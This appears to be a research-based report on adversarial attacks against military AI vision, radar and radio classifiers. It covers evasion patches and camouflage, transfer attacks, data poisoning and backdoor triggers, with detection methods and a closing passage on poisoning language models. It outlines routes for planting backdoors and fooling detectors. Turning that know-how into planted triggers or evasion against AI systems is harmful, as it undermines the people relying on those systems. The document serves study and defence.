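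A looser version holds, at least for untrained networks. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) proved that, for networks with random parameters that choose between two labels, one gradient step flips the decision with a probability of at least 95 per cent. The proof works because the gradient hardly changes within a small distance of the picture. The step's length is of the order of ‖*x*‖/√*d*, where ‖*x*‖ is the square root of the sum of the picture's squared pixel values and *d* is the number of inputs. For 10,000 inputs, that is 1 per cent of ‖*x*‖, times a constant that depends on the network's design.

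The weakness can therefore exist before any training. But an untrained network's decisions are arbitrary, and the proof does not show that the same mechanism is the main cause of the weakness in a trained detector. Near-linearity also does not explain why separately trained models so often fail on the same altered picture.

### Patterns that predict well but break easily

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for the cause in the data. They define a feature as any number *f*(*x*) that a model can compute from a picture *x*. If each picture has a label *y* of +1 or −1, a feature is useful when *y* · *f*(*x*) is positive on average. It is robust when that average stays positive after an opponent makes the worst allowed change to each picture. Some features are useful but not robust, and training does not penalize a model for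 using them.

In their main experiment, the researchers altered each CIFAR-10 training picture slightly until an ordinary model gave it a chosen wrong label, then stored the picture under that label. A person would see, for example, a picture of a dog mislabelled "cat". They trained a new model on only these pictures and tested it on normal ones with correct labels. It scored 63.3 per cent when the wrong labels had been picked at random, and 43.7 per cent when all the pictures in a class had been given the same wrong label. Guessing would score 10 per cent. The slight changes must therefore have contained real information that a model can use to recognise cats.

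Other work supports this. Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment and got 62.0 and 33.4 per cent. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) averaged the perturbations that several networks produced for the same picture. This removed much of the noise and revealed recognisable shapes, such as a frog.

Fragile features resemble the shortcuts that made detectors fail on new terrain, since a model learns both because they help it predict the label. But a fragile feature may predict the label on every kind of terrain, so testing on new terrain would not reveal it.

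Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged that fragile features do not account for every attack. Crawford and colleagues trained four more copies of their model from different random starting points and checked whether each successful attack also changed the copies' scores. With a budget of 1 step in 255, 64 per cent of the successful attacks had little effect on the copies, so they exploited a quirk of one model. With a budget of 8 steps, only 0.2 per cent had little effect on the copies. The team also designed attacks to leave the copies unaffected and used those attacks to repeat the mislabelling experiment. The new models scored 11.3 and 7.8 per cent, about the same as guessing.

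Removing fragile features from the data is also hard. Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training pictures to keep only the features that an adversarially trained model used, and a model trained on them in the ordinary way was fairly robust. In Crawford's replication, such a model was 42.2 per cent accurate under changes of 3 steps in 255 but only 2.0 per cent accurate at 8 steps, because it had learned new fragile features from the rebuilt pictures. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) offers a likely reason: some fragile features are entangled with robust ones.

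### Where the decision boundary runs

A third group of explanations concerns geometry. The decision boundary is the set of pictures on which two labels tie. In a space with thousands of dimensions, it can be close to a picture in one direction and far away in almost all others. In the simple model above, a picture with a score of 2.2 is 2.2 units from the boundary by the shortest route, where distance is the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. In a typical random direction, the boundary is about 220 units away. No change to a picture can be that large, because even an all-black and an all-white picture are only 100 units apart.

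*Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) describes single faint patterns that fool a network on most photographs and often fool other networks too. For one pattern to do this, the boundary between the network's answers must run in similar directions near many different pictures. Szegedy and colleagues suspected that adversarial examples lie in tiny, scattered pockets near almost every picture, but one pattern could hardly work on most photographs if each had its own unrelated pockets. The wide ranges of wrong answers that Goodfellow's team found also count against pockets as a general explanation.

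However, models do have irregular blind spots. The attacks that worked on only one of Crawford's models were in narrow dips in the loss, and a training method that favours smoother loss surfaces removed many of them. This method raised accuracy from 66.5 to 79.1 per cent against attacks limited to changes of 1 step in 255, but made no difference at 5 steps. Geometry describes the weakness well but does not explain why training puts the boundary there.

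### Too many features for the space

One recent candidate explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has internal dimensions. With two dimensions and three features, for example, it can represent the features as arrows 120 degrees apart. Strengthening one feature by 1 then lowers the readings of the other two by 0.5. Ordinary pictures activate few features at once, so this interference stays small. An attacker can slightly activate many unrelated features so that their interference adds up on a feature that affects the model's answer.

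Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this in small artificial networks that represented 100 features in 20 dimensions. More superposition generally made the networks easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In a real image classifier, they could test only the second effect, and only indirectly, because nobody can set the amount of superposition in a real network. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, calculated the best attack on artificial networks from how the networks' features were arranged. Projected gradient descent found almost the same attack. They conclude that superposition is enough to cause the vulnerability but is not the only possible cause.

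*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects this account with fragile features. The researchers used an artificial dataset with fragile features they had chosen in advance. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly those features, and because it had fewer features to store, they overlapped less. The explanations may therefore describe parts of one process, but Gorton and Lewis note that none is widely accepted. A defence based on a single explanation could leave other weaknesses open.

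### Attacking through the model's answers

A black-box attacker cannot compute the gradient but can estimate it if the model returns scores. The attacker brightens one pixel slightly, submits the picture and divides the change in score by the change in brightness to estimate the slope for that pixel. For 10,000 pixels this takes 10,001 queries per step, or about 200,000 for a twenty-step attack.

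Practical methods need far fewer queries to the model than changing one pixel at a time would, because they change many pixels at once. Square Attack, for example, alters square areas at random places and keeps each change that brings the model closer to an error. If the model returns only a label, the attacker can start from a picture that the model already labels wrongly and move it towards the original in small steps, rejecting any step that restores the correct label.

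These methods also help check claims of robustness. A gradient attack may fail because the model is robust, or only because the model's gradients are misleading, which can happen when part of the computation is random. Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, built a network whose internal state starts at random. They report 76.6 per cent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against changes of up to 8 steps in 255, without any adversarial training. They tested the network with Square Attack and attacks computed on a different network, as well as gradient attacks that average over the randomness.

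A guarded network can limit and log queries, so 200,000 near-identical pictures would stand out. If an attacker captures a drone and its software still runs, they can query it without those safeguards.

### Substitute models and transfer

An attacker who cannot see the target model's outputs can train a substitute model on similar data, compute a white-box attack on the substitute, and use the result against the target. This works only if the attack transfers, meaning that it also causes errors in a model it was not designed for.

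Szegedy and colleagues tested transfer by splitting 60,000 handwritten digits into two halves and training separate networks on each. The smallest changes that always fooled one network produced an error rate of only 5.9 per cent in a network of the same design trained on the other half. When they enlarged the changes by about 60 per cent, the error rate rose to 43 per cent, compared with 2.7 per cent for random noise of the same size. An attacker who relies on transfer therefore usually has to make larger changes than one who knows the target model.

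Attacks plausibly transfer between models because the models share features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on their mislabelled pictures. Attacks made using the original model most often fooled the designs that had learned most from those pictures. In the artificial networks of Stevinson and colleagues, the transfer rate rose from 5 to 98 per cent as the models' internal arrangements of features became more alike.

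### What lowers transfer

Adversarial training lowers transfer substantially. Mądry and colleagues attacked their resistant CIFAR-10 network with seven-step attacks from three sources:

| Where the attacker computed the change | Accuracy of the resistant network |
|---|---|
| The network itself | 50.0% |
| A separately trained copy, also resistant | 64.2% |
| A copy with ordinary training | 86.0% |
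| No attack | 87.3% |

An attacker who used an ordinary substitute model gained almost nothing, while one who copied the defender's training method did much better. Mądry and colleagues also found that larger networks were less vulnerable to transferred attacks.

Combining several similar models helps much less. Goodfellow and colleagues averaged the outputs of twelve networks that differed only in their random settings during training. The group still misclassified 87.9 per cent of digits when the attack targeted one member, and 91.1 per cent when it targeted all twelve. The networks evidently had similar weaknesses because they had been trained in similar ways on the same data.

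These experiments used small, publicly available pictures, so they do not show how well attacks transfer to military models. Secret training data and an unusual sensor should make it harder to build a good substitute model. But if the developers started from a public pretrained model, an enemy can download it and begin with many of the same features. An enemy who steals or copies the finished model can develop attacks on it directly, without relying on transfer.

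## Do these attacks work outside the laboratory?

The attacks described so far change the numbers in an image file. A physical attack changes the object or its surroundings, with paint, netting or stickers, before a camera records them. Such attacks have sharply lowered detectors' scores for real cars viewed from up to 60 metres away, but they failed almost completely in a desert trial from greater heights. The best-known battlefield cases involve simpler trickery.

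### What a pattern has to survive

A faint perturbation works only if its thousands of small changes reach the right pixels at the right strength, and nothing outdoors guarantees that.

The most obvious obstacle to these attacks is distance. Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, designed patterns 160 pixels wide and printed them on sheets 4 feet (1.2 metres) across. In a satellite image with 30-centimetre pixels, such a sheet is 4 pixels wide. Each of those pixels blends a block of 40 by 40 pixels from the design, so finer detail disappears. Even small changes of scale can matter. In one purely digital example, shrinking either the pattern or the picture to 89.5 per cent of its size removed the effect.

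An adversarial pattern printed on a vehicle looks compressed from an angle and distorted on a curved bonnet. Printers cannot reproduce every colour on a screen, and sunlight, shade and glare alter the colours they do produce. Movement and dust blur neighbouring colours. Video compression discards fine detail, which makes up most of a faint perturbation. A drone may record 30 frames a second, so the pattern has to work in most of them rather than in a single well-chosen photograph. If the drone also carries a thermal camera or radar, a pattern that depends on colour may have no effect on those images.

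### Averaging over conditions

Designers handle this variety by optimising one pattern for many conditions at once. The usual method is called expectation over transformation. It looks for the pattern *p* that solves this problem:

maximise the average over *t* of L(θ, A(*x*, *p*, *t*), *y*)

Here A(*x*, *p*, *t*) is the picture *x* after software pastes in the pattern *p* under condition *t*, which might be a particular size, rotation and brightness. The program draws conditions at random, calculates which changes to the pattern would raise the average loss, makes those changes and repeats.

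Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, used a version of this method to hide cars. They varied the pattern's size, rotated it by up to 20 degrees either way, and altered its brightness and contrast. The program then adjusted the pattern to lower the detector's highest objectness score, which estimates how likely a box is to contain an object. It also penalised colours that a printer cannot match and abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels.

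Averaging makes the pattern weaker in any single view, because a change that lowers the score at one distance may raise it at another, and only changes that help in most conditions are kept. Suppose that, in the previous section's 10,000-pixel model, the best compromise moves the score a tenth as far as a pattern computed for one exact view. To get the same effect, the attacker must change each pixel ten times as much, by 0.3 of the brightness range instead of 0.03, which anyone would notice.

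The pattern also has to be coarser, because alternating light and dark specks merge into grey at a distance, while large blobs remain visible. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, measured the effect of coarseness by digitally adding patterned strips around cars. Strips designed with no penalty for abrupt colour changes cut the detector's scores by 33 per cent. A moderate penalty increased the cut to 81 per cent, but a very heavy one left the strips almost a single colour and reduced the cut to 47 per cent.

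Designing a patch for more conditions does not always make it work better. Du and colleagues also designed patches using simulated snow, rain, fog and autumn leaves, but these did worse than the others even on test pictures with simulated weather. Woo and Lee suggest that heavy weather partly hides the pattern during design and pulls the optimisation in inconsistent directions.

Most designers therefore use an adversarial patch instead of faint changes. A patch covers a limited area but can contain any printable colour. The result is usually conspicuous. *VFACamou* (2026), a study of camouflage against drones, notes that people easily spot adversarial camouflage. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) proposes patterns closer to ordinary camouflage, with a restricted range of colours, but states that it does not claim physical stealth. So a pattern that hides a vehicle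 from software may draw an analyst's attention to it.

### Printed patches seen from the air

Du and colleagues tested their patches in the field on three civilian cars. They filmed one scene from the tenth floor of a building, 40 metres up, and another from a drone at 60 metres. One design was a sheet of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the roof. The other consisted of three strips on the ground around the car, each 3.2 metres long. The researchers had full knowledge of the detector. These are their results for the street below the building, with the printed patches on or around parked cars in sunlight:

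| Pattern | Fall in score, edited pictures | Fall in score, real grey car | Fall in score, real white car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computed, on the roof | 71% | 75% | 72% |
| Computed, on the ground | 81% | 57% | 25% |
| Random, on the roof | 29% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Random, on the ground | 22% | Not tested | Not tested |

The ground strips did better than the roof patch in edited pictures but worse in the street. A plausible explanation from Woo and Lee, who reused these field results, is that a roof patch moves with the car and stays in view, while the strips work only if they are in the right position relative to the car.

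A lower score does not always mean a missed car. In the drone scene, a white car with a roof patch kept 75 per cent of its average score. At that rate, a score of 0.9 would fall to 0.67, which is still a detection at a threshold of 0.5. A blue car in the shade kept only 21 per cent of its average score.

The lack of field results for random patterns matters more. The field test compared computed patches only with bare cars, so we can't tell how much the computation added outdoors. In Woo and Lee's edited pictures, a random pattern on the roof cut the detector's average precision from 56 to 20 per cent, and a computed one cut it to 6 per cent. Evidently, covering the roof with almost anything unusual causes much of the drop.

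Hartnett and colleagues had much less success with a Jeep in the Californian desert. They attached patches to the Jeep, laid others along its route and recorded 22 video sequences from a drone, mostly at 400 feet (about 120 metres). They found no frame in which a printed patch worked as intended. Their patches had worked when added digitally. For a detector trained on aerial pictures of cars, the larger patch cut average precision from 0.45 to zero, while a random patch cut it to 0.27.

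The researchers' employer, the RAND Corporation, published a broader study of the military threat, *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022). It concluded that many attacks meant to hide objects are infeasible in operations. Its account of what appears to be the same desert trial is slightly more favourable to the attacker. The study reports that the patches made two detectors split the Jeep into separate objects at 100 feet (30 metres), but that the effect disappeared above roughly that height because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern.

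The street and desert trials gave such different results partly because the attackers had different information. Du and colleagues computed their patches from hundreds of pictures of the test sites, taken from the same heights as the later test. Hartnett and colleagues used existing collections of satellite, aircraft and drone pictures, and allowed for changes of scale in only one patch. They also designed their patches to distract the detector with false objects instead of directly lowering its score for the vehicle. The street trial therefore represents an enemy who knows the detector, the place and the flight height, while the desert trial is closer to an enemy who knows only the detector. Better patches might have done more in the desert.

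### Scale models

Researchers who want to test armoured vehicles often have to use scale models. In *Adversarial artificial intelligence*, Yu and Chopra of the US Army's Engineer Research and Development Center studied how changes in appearance degrade a neural network's recognition of the M2 Bradley infantry fighting vehicle and the M1064 mortar carrier. They photographed 1/35-scale plastic models with a smartphone, trained classifiers and mocked up altered versions of the vehicles.

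At that scale, a 6.5-metre Bradley is about 19 centimetres long, and a photograph of the scale model from one metre away has the same geometry as a photograph of the real vehicle from 35 metres, but without the dust, haze or vibration. Yu and Chopra call their work an initial foray. It can help identify which visible changes are worth testing on a real Bradley, but it cannot establish the failure rate on a real one.

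Many tests on civilian vehicles also use scale models, even when they are described as physical or real-world tests. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) used 1/24-scale model Audis. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) wrapped a 1/18-scale car in printed film and reports success rates of 66 to 73 per cent against three families of detector. These rates were lower than in simulation, which the researchers attribute mainly to differences between the simulated and real scenes.

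*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports complete success with 18-centimetre printed cars placed in front of projected photographs, but the researchers had so few pictures that they considered average precision unreliable. All these tests involve printing and a real camera, which makes them harder than editing a file, but they omit most of the difficulties of distance and weather.

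### Heat, radar and radio

*Infrared Adversarial Car Stickers* (2024) reports the best-controlled field test. Two real Mercedes cars in car parks carried stickers whose shapes were computed to hide the cars from a detector using a heat camera. With the engines running, the detector missed the cars in 91.5 per cent of images. It missed them in 6.2 per cent when the stickers were cut into random shapes, and in 0.7 per cent when the cars were bare. After the engines had been off for an hour, it still missed cars with the computed stickers in 88.4 per cent of images. The comparison with random stickers shows that the computed shapes caused most of the effect, which Du and colleagues' field test could not show.

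The infrared test, though, provides little evidence about drones because the camera stood on a tripod one to two metres high. The 3,688 images came from 30 videos of two cars of the same model on a sunny day. Many of the images must therefore have been very similar.

Attacks on radar imagery have been tested only in simulation. A corner reflector is three metal plates at right angles that reflect microwaves back towards their source, creating a bright spot in a SAR image. Zhang and colleagues digitally added the reflection from a one-foot reflector to the centre of each vehicle in a set of SAR images. The detector's average precision fell from 57 to 32 per cent. Reflectors placed randomly in the scene had no effect, and retraining the detector on images with reflectors restored its average precision to 56 per cent. The reflector at the vehicle's centre covered part of the vehicle's own signal,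 so this result is closer to ordinary concealment than to an adversarial example.

*SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025) calculates where to place several reflectors on and around a target, and how to angle them. Earlier simulations assumed that the attacker knew the radar's direction of approach, whereas *SAIPAS* averages over many directions, much as patch designers average over camera angles. Four reflectors fooled one recognition model 69.1 per cent of the time when the attacker had full knowledge of the model. The researchers note that nobody has yet validated such an attack against a real radar in flight. Research on making radar models more resistant has a similar gap, as in *ARMOR* (Wickramasinghe, Ye and colleagues, 2026), which trains models against digital changes to finished images.

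Experts disagree on whether reflectors would give the target away. Lemeire and colleagues argue that subtlety matters less in radar because people find SAR images hard to read and rely more on software. Zhang and colleagues reply that bright spots are easy to find even without AI and may prompt the other side to send a camera.

In radio, the target is often a classifier that identifies a signal's modulation, the way a transmitter encodes data in a radio wave. Interception systems and some jammers use such classifiers to choose which signals to intercept or jam. The attacker transmits a weak extra signal, and the budget limits its power. The extra signal changes on its way to the receiver, just as a painted pattern looks different with distance and angle. *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers* (2020) found that an attack designed for the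 route to one receiver affects only that receiver, although an attacker can also design one signal to fool several receivers.

Sandler, Relich and colleagues (2022) tested attacks with real radio equipment in *Real-time Over-the-air Adversarial Perturbations for Digital Communications using Deep Neural Networks*. The signal they added depended only on the type of modulation, so the transmitter did not have to recalculate it for each message or synchronise it exactly. They report that the attack worked over the air. The experiment goes further than the radar simulations because the signals crossed a real channel, but the receiver was not a military interception system.

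### Tyres, wooden launchers and a cardboard box

Satellite pictures from 2023 showed car tyres laid across the wings of Russian bombers at Engels air base. Some observers first thought the tyres were protection against drones. In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that tyres on the wings make it hard for many computer-vision models to recognise a plane, according to the defence news site The War Zone.

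Moore is an informed source on how the models behave, but not on why Russian crews laid out the tyres. If the crews meant to confuse missiles that compare a camera image with stored pictures, they were targeting machine vision. Even then, the method would require no calculation, since tyres change an aircraft's outline and texture much as snow does. There is no public count of attacks that failed because of the tyres.

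Ukraine's decoys are a clearer case of conventional deception. The Washington Post reported in August 2022 that wooden copies of American HIMARS rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles, according to Ukrainian officials. The copies worked because they looked like real launchers to the people using video from Russian drones.

In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), the defence analyst Paul Scharre recounts a test of a robot that DARPA's engineers had trained to detect people using machine vision. Eight US Marines tried to reach it undetected, and all of them succeeded. Two somersaulted across the ground, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree. Scharre heard the story from a DARPA official close to the project, but it describes a single informal trial of a prototype.

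A person watching would have noticed the moving box at once, so the trick meets the Pentagon's usual criterion for an adversarial instance. But the Marines guessed that the model's training pictures showed people walking, so they moved differently. They did not compute a perturbation or know the model's parameters. None of these cases shows that a computed pattern has worked in combat, though the tyres and the box suggest that an enemy may not need one.

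### How much does this matter in practice?

DARPA describes these attacks as "theoretical" and says they "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings". DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) adds that most demonstrations took place in laboratories, where researchers controlled the data and had access to the model's internals. DARPA regards the risk to military systems as largely unknown, and set up its SABER programme to measure it.

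Sceptics such as Zhang and colleagues go further and argue that an enemy would usually achieve more by putting the same effort into methods cheaper than adversarial patterns. They calculate that hiding a target from surveillance at realistic distances would require patterns at least the size of football fields. They also note that once defenders discover a pattern, they can retrain the model to recognise it.

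They tested this idea on software that identifies speakers by voice, using Mandarin recordings of 100 people:

| Change to the recording | Speakers correctly identified |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Computed adversarial noise | 70% |
| Ordinary static | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

Two crude changes did more damage than the computed one. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the researchers had designed the computed noise to fool a different kind of software, which transcribes speech. The crude changes were also easier to detect. A radio test supports the sceptics' broader point that real conditions are difficult. After transmission, even the unaltered recordings contained too much static for the transcription software to work.

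Cyberattacks are another alternative to adversarial attacks. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) warns that attacks on a system's ordinary software and networks may be a larger risk than attacks on its AI. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) also says that cyberattacks on AI systems are often more practical than mathematical attacks, if the attacker can get into the system. A tank crew usually cannot, so this objection applies mainly to enemies who have a choice of methods.

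Some of RAND's arguments are weaker than its general conclusion. It says attackers are hindered by needing to know the target model, but lacking that knowledge made little difference in its own digital test with small colour pictures. The attack cut accuracy from 73 to 8 per cent with full knowledge of the model, and to 18 per cent without knowledge of its design or training data. RAND also calculates that a pattern with a 99 per cent success rate would still expose a vehicle every 3.3 seconds in video at 30 frames a second. That calculation treats each frame as independent, which is unrealistic for paint, so the detections are likely to come in clusters with long gaps between them.

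The first reply to the sceptics is that successful attacks might be kept secret. An army with a working pattern would have good reason to hide it, and its victim might never find out, because a missed tank leaves no detection for anyone to check. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that attacks of this kind are hard to notice. The lack of public cases is therefore not proof of safety. But the possibility of secrecy is not evidence that any attacks took place, since there could be no public cases whether there had been many successful attacks or none.

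The argument about autonomy is stronger. In 2019 the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, warned that armed forces and other institutions become more vulnerable as they hand critical tasks to AI. Analysts who review images can notice a conspicuous pattern, but that risk to the attacker disappears if nobody reviews them. Autonomous weapons also get closer to their targets. Fooling a distant surveillance aircraft may require a pattern the size of a football field, but a drone that picks its own target eventually flies within the 30 to 60 metres at which printed patches have had some effect. The sceptics' case is therefore much stronger for long-range surveillance with human review than for autonomous weapons at close range.

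RAND's conclusion also covers only attempts to hide something. Zhang and colleagues did not examine attacks that create false targets to overwhelm analysts, and the patches from the desert project may be better suited to those attacks. When Hartnett and colleagues digitally added a patch to pictures of a military Humvee, average precision fell from 0.71 to 0.02, but average recall fell only from 0.77 to 0.73. The detector still found the Humvee but also reported many objects that did not exist. Printed patches also produced false detections in close-up phone photographs, but not in the drone footage.

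## How can an enemy corrupt or copy a model before the battle?

A pattern on a tank must work despite distance, weather and glare to mislead a detector. An enemy who gets to the model earlier can instead poison or copy it. Poisoning means corrupting the training data or the model's parameters, which can build in a weakness that a simple painted mark later triggers. Copying the model lets the enemy test an evasion attack in private.

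### How a few bad examples move the boundary

Suppose a model scores each picture from 0 to 1, and training only chooses the threshold that separates lorries from tanks. The training set has 500 lorries, all scoring below 0.5, and 500 tanks, all scoring above it, with 20 of the tanks between 0.5 and 0.6. An attacker adds 30 pictures that score in that range and labels them "lorry". A threshold of 0.5 now gets those 30 pictures wrong, while a threshold of 0.6 gets only the 20 real tanks wrong, so training moves the threshold to 0.6. The added pictures make up 2.9 per cent of the training set, and the model now misses 4 per cent of the real tanks.

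Rare targets are the easiest to poison because the attacker can add false examples where there are few real ones to outweigh them. If the range had held 200 real tanks, the same 30 pictures would not have moved the threshold.

This is a dirty-label attack, and anyone who checked the 30 pictures could see that the labels were wrong. In a clean-label attack, the labels stay correct. The attacker might make faint changes to a picture of a lorry so that it still looks like a lorry, but its features inside the network resemble those of a particular tank. Training on the picture then makes the network more likely to label that tank "lorry".

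### Why a backdoor passes the test

The shifted threshold would show up in an ordinary test, because the model would miss about 4 per cent of the test tanks. A backdoor avoids this. The attacker puts a chosen mark, the trigger, on some training pictures and labels them all "lorry". In a simple model, the score for "tank" is then

score = *v* + *b* · *t*

Here *v* is the score from the vehicle itself, *t* is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, and *b* is the weight that the model learns for the trigger. Suppose training sets *b* to −5. If a tank without the trigger scores 2.2, the model assigns a probability of 0.90 that it is a tank. Adding the trigger lowers the score to −2.8 and the probability to 0.06. In an ordinary test set *t* is always 0, so *b* cannot affect any answer, however many pictures the set contains.

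Testers could add triggers to the inputs, but they would have to guess roughly the right one. A square of 5 by 5 black or white pixels has 33.5 million possible patterns and can go in 9,216 places in a 100-by-100-pixel picture. A near match may be enough, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the TrojAI programme at IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. But the trigger can also be a colour filter over the whole picture, or an everyday object such as a red car. The National Academies call testing against all possible triggers intractable.

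### Routes into a military model

Public image collections are too large to check by hand, and some are spread over many web servers. If a server's owner lets its address expire, an attacker can buy the address and supply altered pictures to everyone who later downloads the collection. A speaker described this method at the Black Hat security conference in 2023.

Labelling contractors see the pictures and choose the labels, so a dishonest employee could carry out a dirty-label attack without breaking into anything. Project Maven volunteers wrote expletives on images, which suggests how easily bad labels can enter a military dataset, though the volunteers were not attacking the model. Insiders can also sabotage the training itself. Reese and colleagues cite a report that an intern at the Chinese company ByteDance did this by changing the code.

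Developers who start from downloaded weights inherit whatever is in them. BadNets, an early demonstration, showed that a backdoor in an image classifier can survive retraining for a new task. An attacker can also edit the parameters directly, without the original training data, or hide the backdoor in the network's design. Researchers have distributed a tampered model by publishing it under a name that resembled the real one. Security researchers at the company Wiz gained unauthorised access to private models on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models.

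An enemy can corrupt a model without breaking into any system if the model is retrained on pictures from the field. For example, an army could paint the same mark on its lorries for several months. The other side's analysts would correctly label them as lorries, and the retrained model may learn to identify lorries by the mark. The army could then paint the mark on its tanks so that the model labels them as lorries too. This works only if the model relies on the mark more than on the vehicle's shape, which the army can't check without a copy of the model. The National Academies describe the risk as an inherent trade-off of retraining on operational data.

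Reese and colleagues say that hidden triggers are "not currently being seen in the wild". Most known incidents are demonstrations by researchers or use cruder methods, such as ordinary malicious code inside a model file. The TrojAI teams scanned models in public repositories and found no coordinated attacks, although a backdoor in a military model would be unlikely to appear there.

### Poisoning a military vehicle detector

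In *AutoDetect*, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) at the Dutch research organisation TNO tested poisoning on military vehicle detection. They collected 1,456 public pictures showing 2,438 civilian cars, military trucks and tanks. Their modified version of an existing attack, BadDet, adds a colourful square patch to some of the training pictures and changes their labels to "military truck". At test time, the patch is meant to make the detector call other vehicles trucks.

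These are the results for one common detector, YOLOv10, with patches from 10 to 50 pixels wide. The F1 score combines precision and recall on unaltered pictures:

| Training pictures poisoned | Attack success with the patch | F1 score without the patch |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 94.9% |
| 20% | 5–10% | 88–92% |
| 30% | 17–39% | 80–86% |
| 40% | 37–50% | 65–77% |

An older detector, YOLOv3, gave the highest success rate, 52.2 per cent, but only when 40 per cent of the pictures were poisoned. Its F1 score also fell from 94.2 to 71.5 per cent, a loss that an ordinary test would reveal. The detectors also mislabelled vehicles as trucks in pictures without the patch, often at least as frequently as in pictures with it, so much of the apparent success came from the false labels rather than the trigger.

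The attack thus failed to produce a proper backdoor. It did better in its original tests on everyday photographs, succeeding 75.7 per cent of the time on one collection when 30 per cent of the pictures were poisoned. The military dataset was small and most of its pictures were taken from the ground, so the result is weak evidence about detectors for drones. Liezenga and colleagues consider poisoning attacks on object detectors underdeveloped, and expect clean-label methods to be more dangerous if someone adapts them from classifiers to detectors.

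### Finding poisoned pictures

The same team built AutoDetect to screen pictures before training. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture, then rebuilds it. The team trained this network on everyday photographs, so it rebuilds familiar scenes well but odd printed patterns badly. The software measures the error at each pixel, averages it over every window of 25 by 25 pixels and keeps the highest average. It flags the picture if that value exceeds a set limit, for example one that 95 per cent of the windows in clean pictures stay below.

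AutoDetect had an AUROC of 0.941 on the military pictures, which means that a randomly chosen poisoned picture gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one about 94 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 0.5. AutoDetect scored 0.965 and 0.970 on two collections of everyday photographs. PAD, an existing method for locating patches, scored 0.902 on the military pictures but only 0.633 on the larger everyday collection.

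Even software with a good score can raise many false alarms when few pictures are poisoned. Suppose it catches 95 per cent of poisoned pictures and wrongly flags 5 per cent of clean ones. In a set of 10,000 pictures with 100 poisoned, it would flag 95 poisoned pictures and 495 clean ones. Checking those 590 by hand is still far less work than checking all 10,000.

Small patches are a more serious problem. In everyday photographs, the score fell to 0.80 for patches 20 pixels wide and to 0.50, no better than guessing, for patches 10 pixels wide. Liezenga and colleagues doubt that patches this small can poison a model effectively. But when they poisoned 30 per cent of the pictures in a test of YOLOv10, the 10-pixel patch had the highest success rate, 39.4 per cent, though false labels may explain part of that. They tested only digital patches, and they do not expect AutoDetect to work well against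 poisoning without patches.

### Searching the finished model

A buyer who receives only a finished model has no training pictures to screen. TrojAI, which began in 2020, focused on this problem. Its testers trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors, and ran competitions in which research teams' software had to identify the ones with backdoors.

Some teams looked for statistical oddities in the parameters. This is fast and works best on small models when other clean and poisoned models are available for comparison, but in large models the signs become too faint. Trigger inversion, which works much like an evasion attack, was more successful overall. For each wrong label, the software searches for a small pattern that pushes many clean pictures towards that label. If it finds an unusually effective pattern, the model probably has a backdoor.

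This search is slow for object detectors because the software has to consider many boxes as well as many labels. Older scanners took an average of 50 hours per model. A team led by Purdue University cut this to a few hundred seconds by concentrating on the most promising labels and boxes. Its software had AUROC scores of 0.96 and 0.93 in the two object-detection rounds. In a round on models that identify malicious network traffic, the trigger-inversion entry scored only 0.71.

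The high scores are partly the result of tuning. Detectors from one image-classification round often did much worse when the testers ran them on models from another. Some detectors also struggled with unreliable triggers. The testers ran four detectors that had perfect scores in a language-model round on 12 models whose triggers worked less than 95 per cent of the time. Results varied widely, and the worst detector did little better than guessing. But in an earlier round on question-answering models, weaker triggers typically lowered the score by less than 0.05. An unreliable trigger can still be useful to an enemy who has many chances to show it to the model.

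False alarms were a persistent problem, partly because clean models contain what Reese and colleagues call natural trojans. These are shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, that nobody planted but that an attacker could use as triggers. A detector that flags one may have found a real weakness, even though it has not found sabotage.

Removing a backdoor is harder than finding one. One TrojAI method retrains the model on randomly labelled pictures until it no longer performs its task or responds to the backdoor, then retrains it for the task on a small, correctly labelled set. Such methods can reduce the danger, but Reese and colleagues consider complete removal an unsolved problem.

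### When clean data strengthens the poison

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that diluting poisoned data with plenty of clean data gives language models little protection. The number of poisoned documents needed for a backdoor stayed nearly the same as the models grew from 600 million to 13 billion parameters and their training sets grew in proportion.

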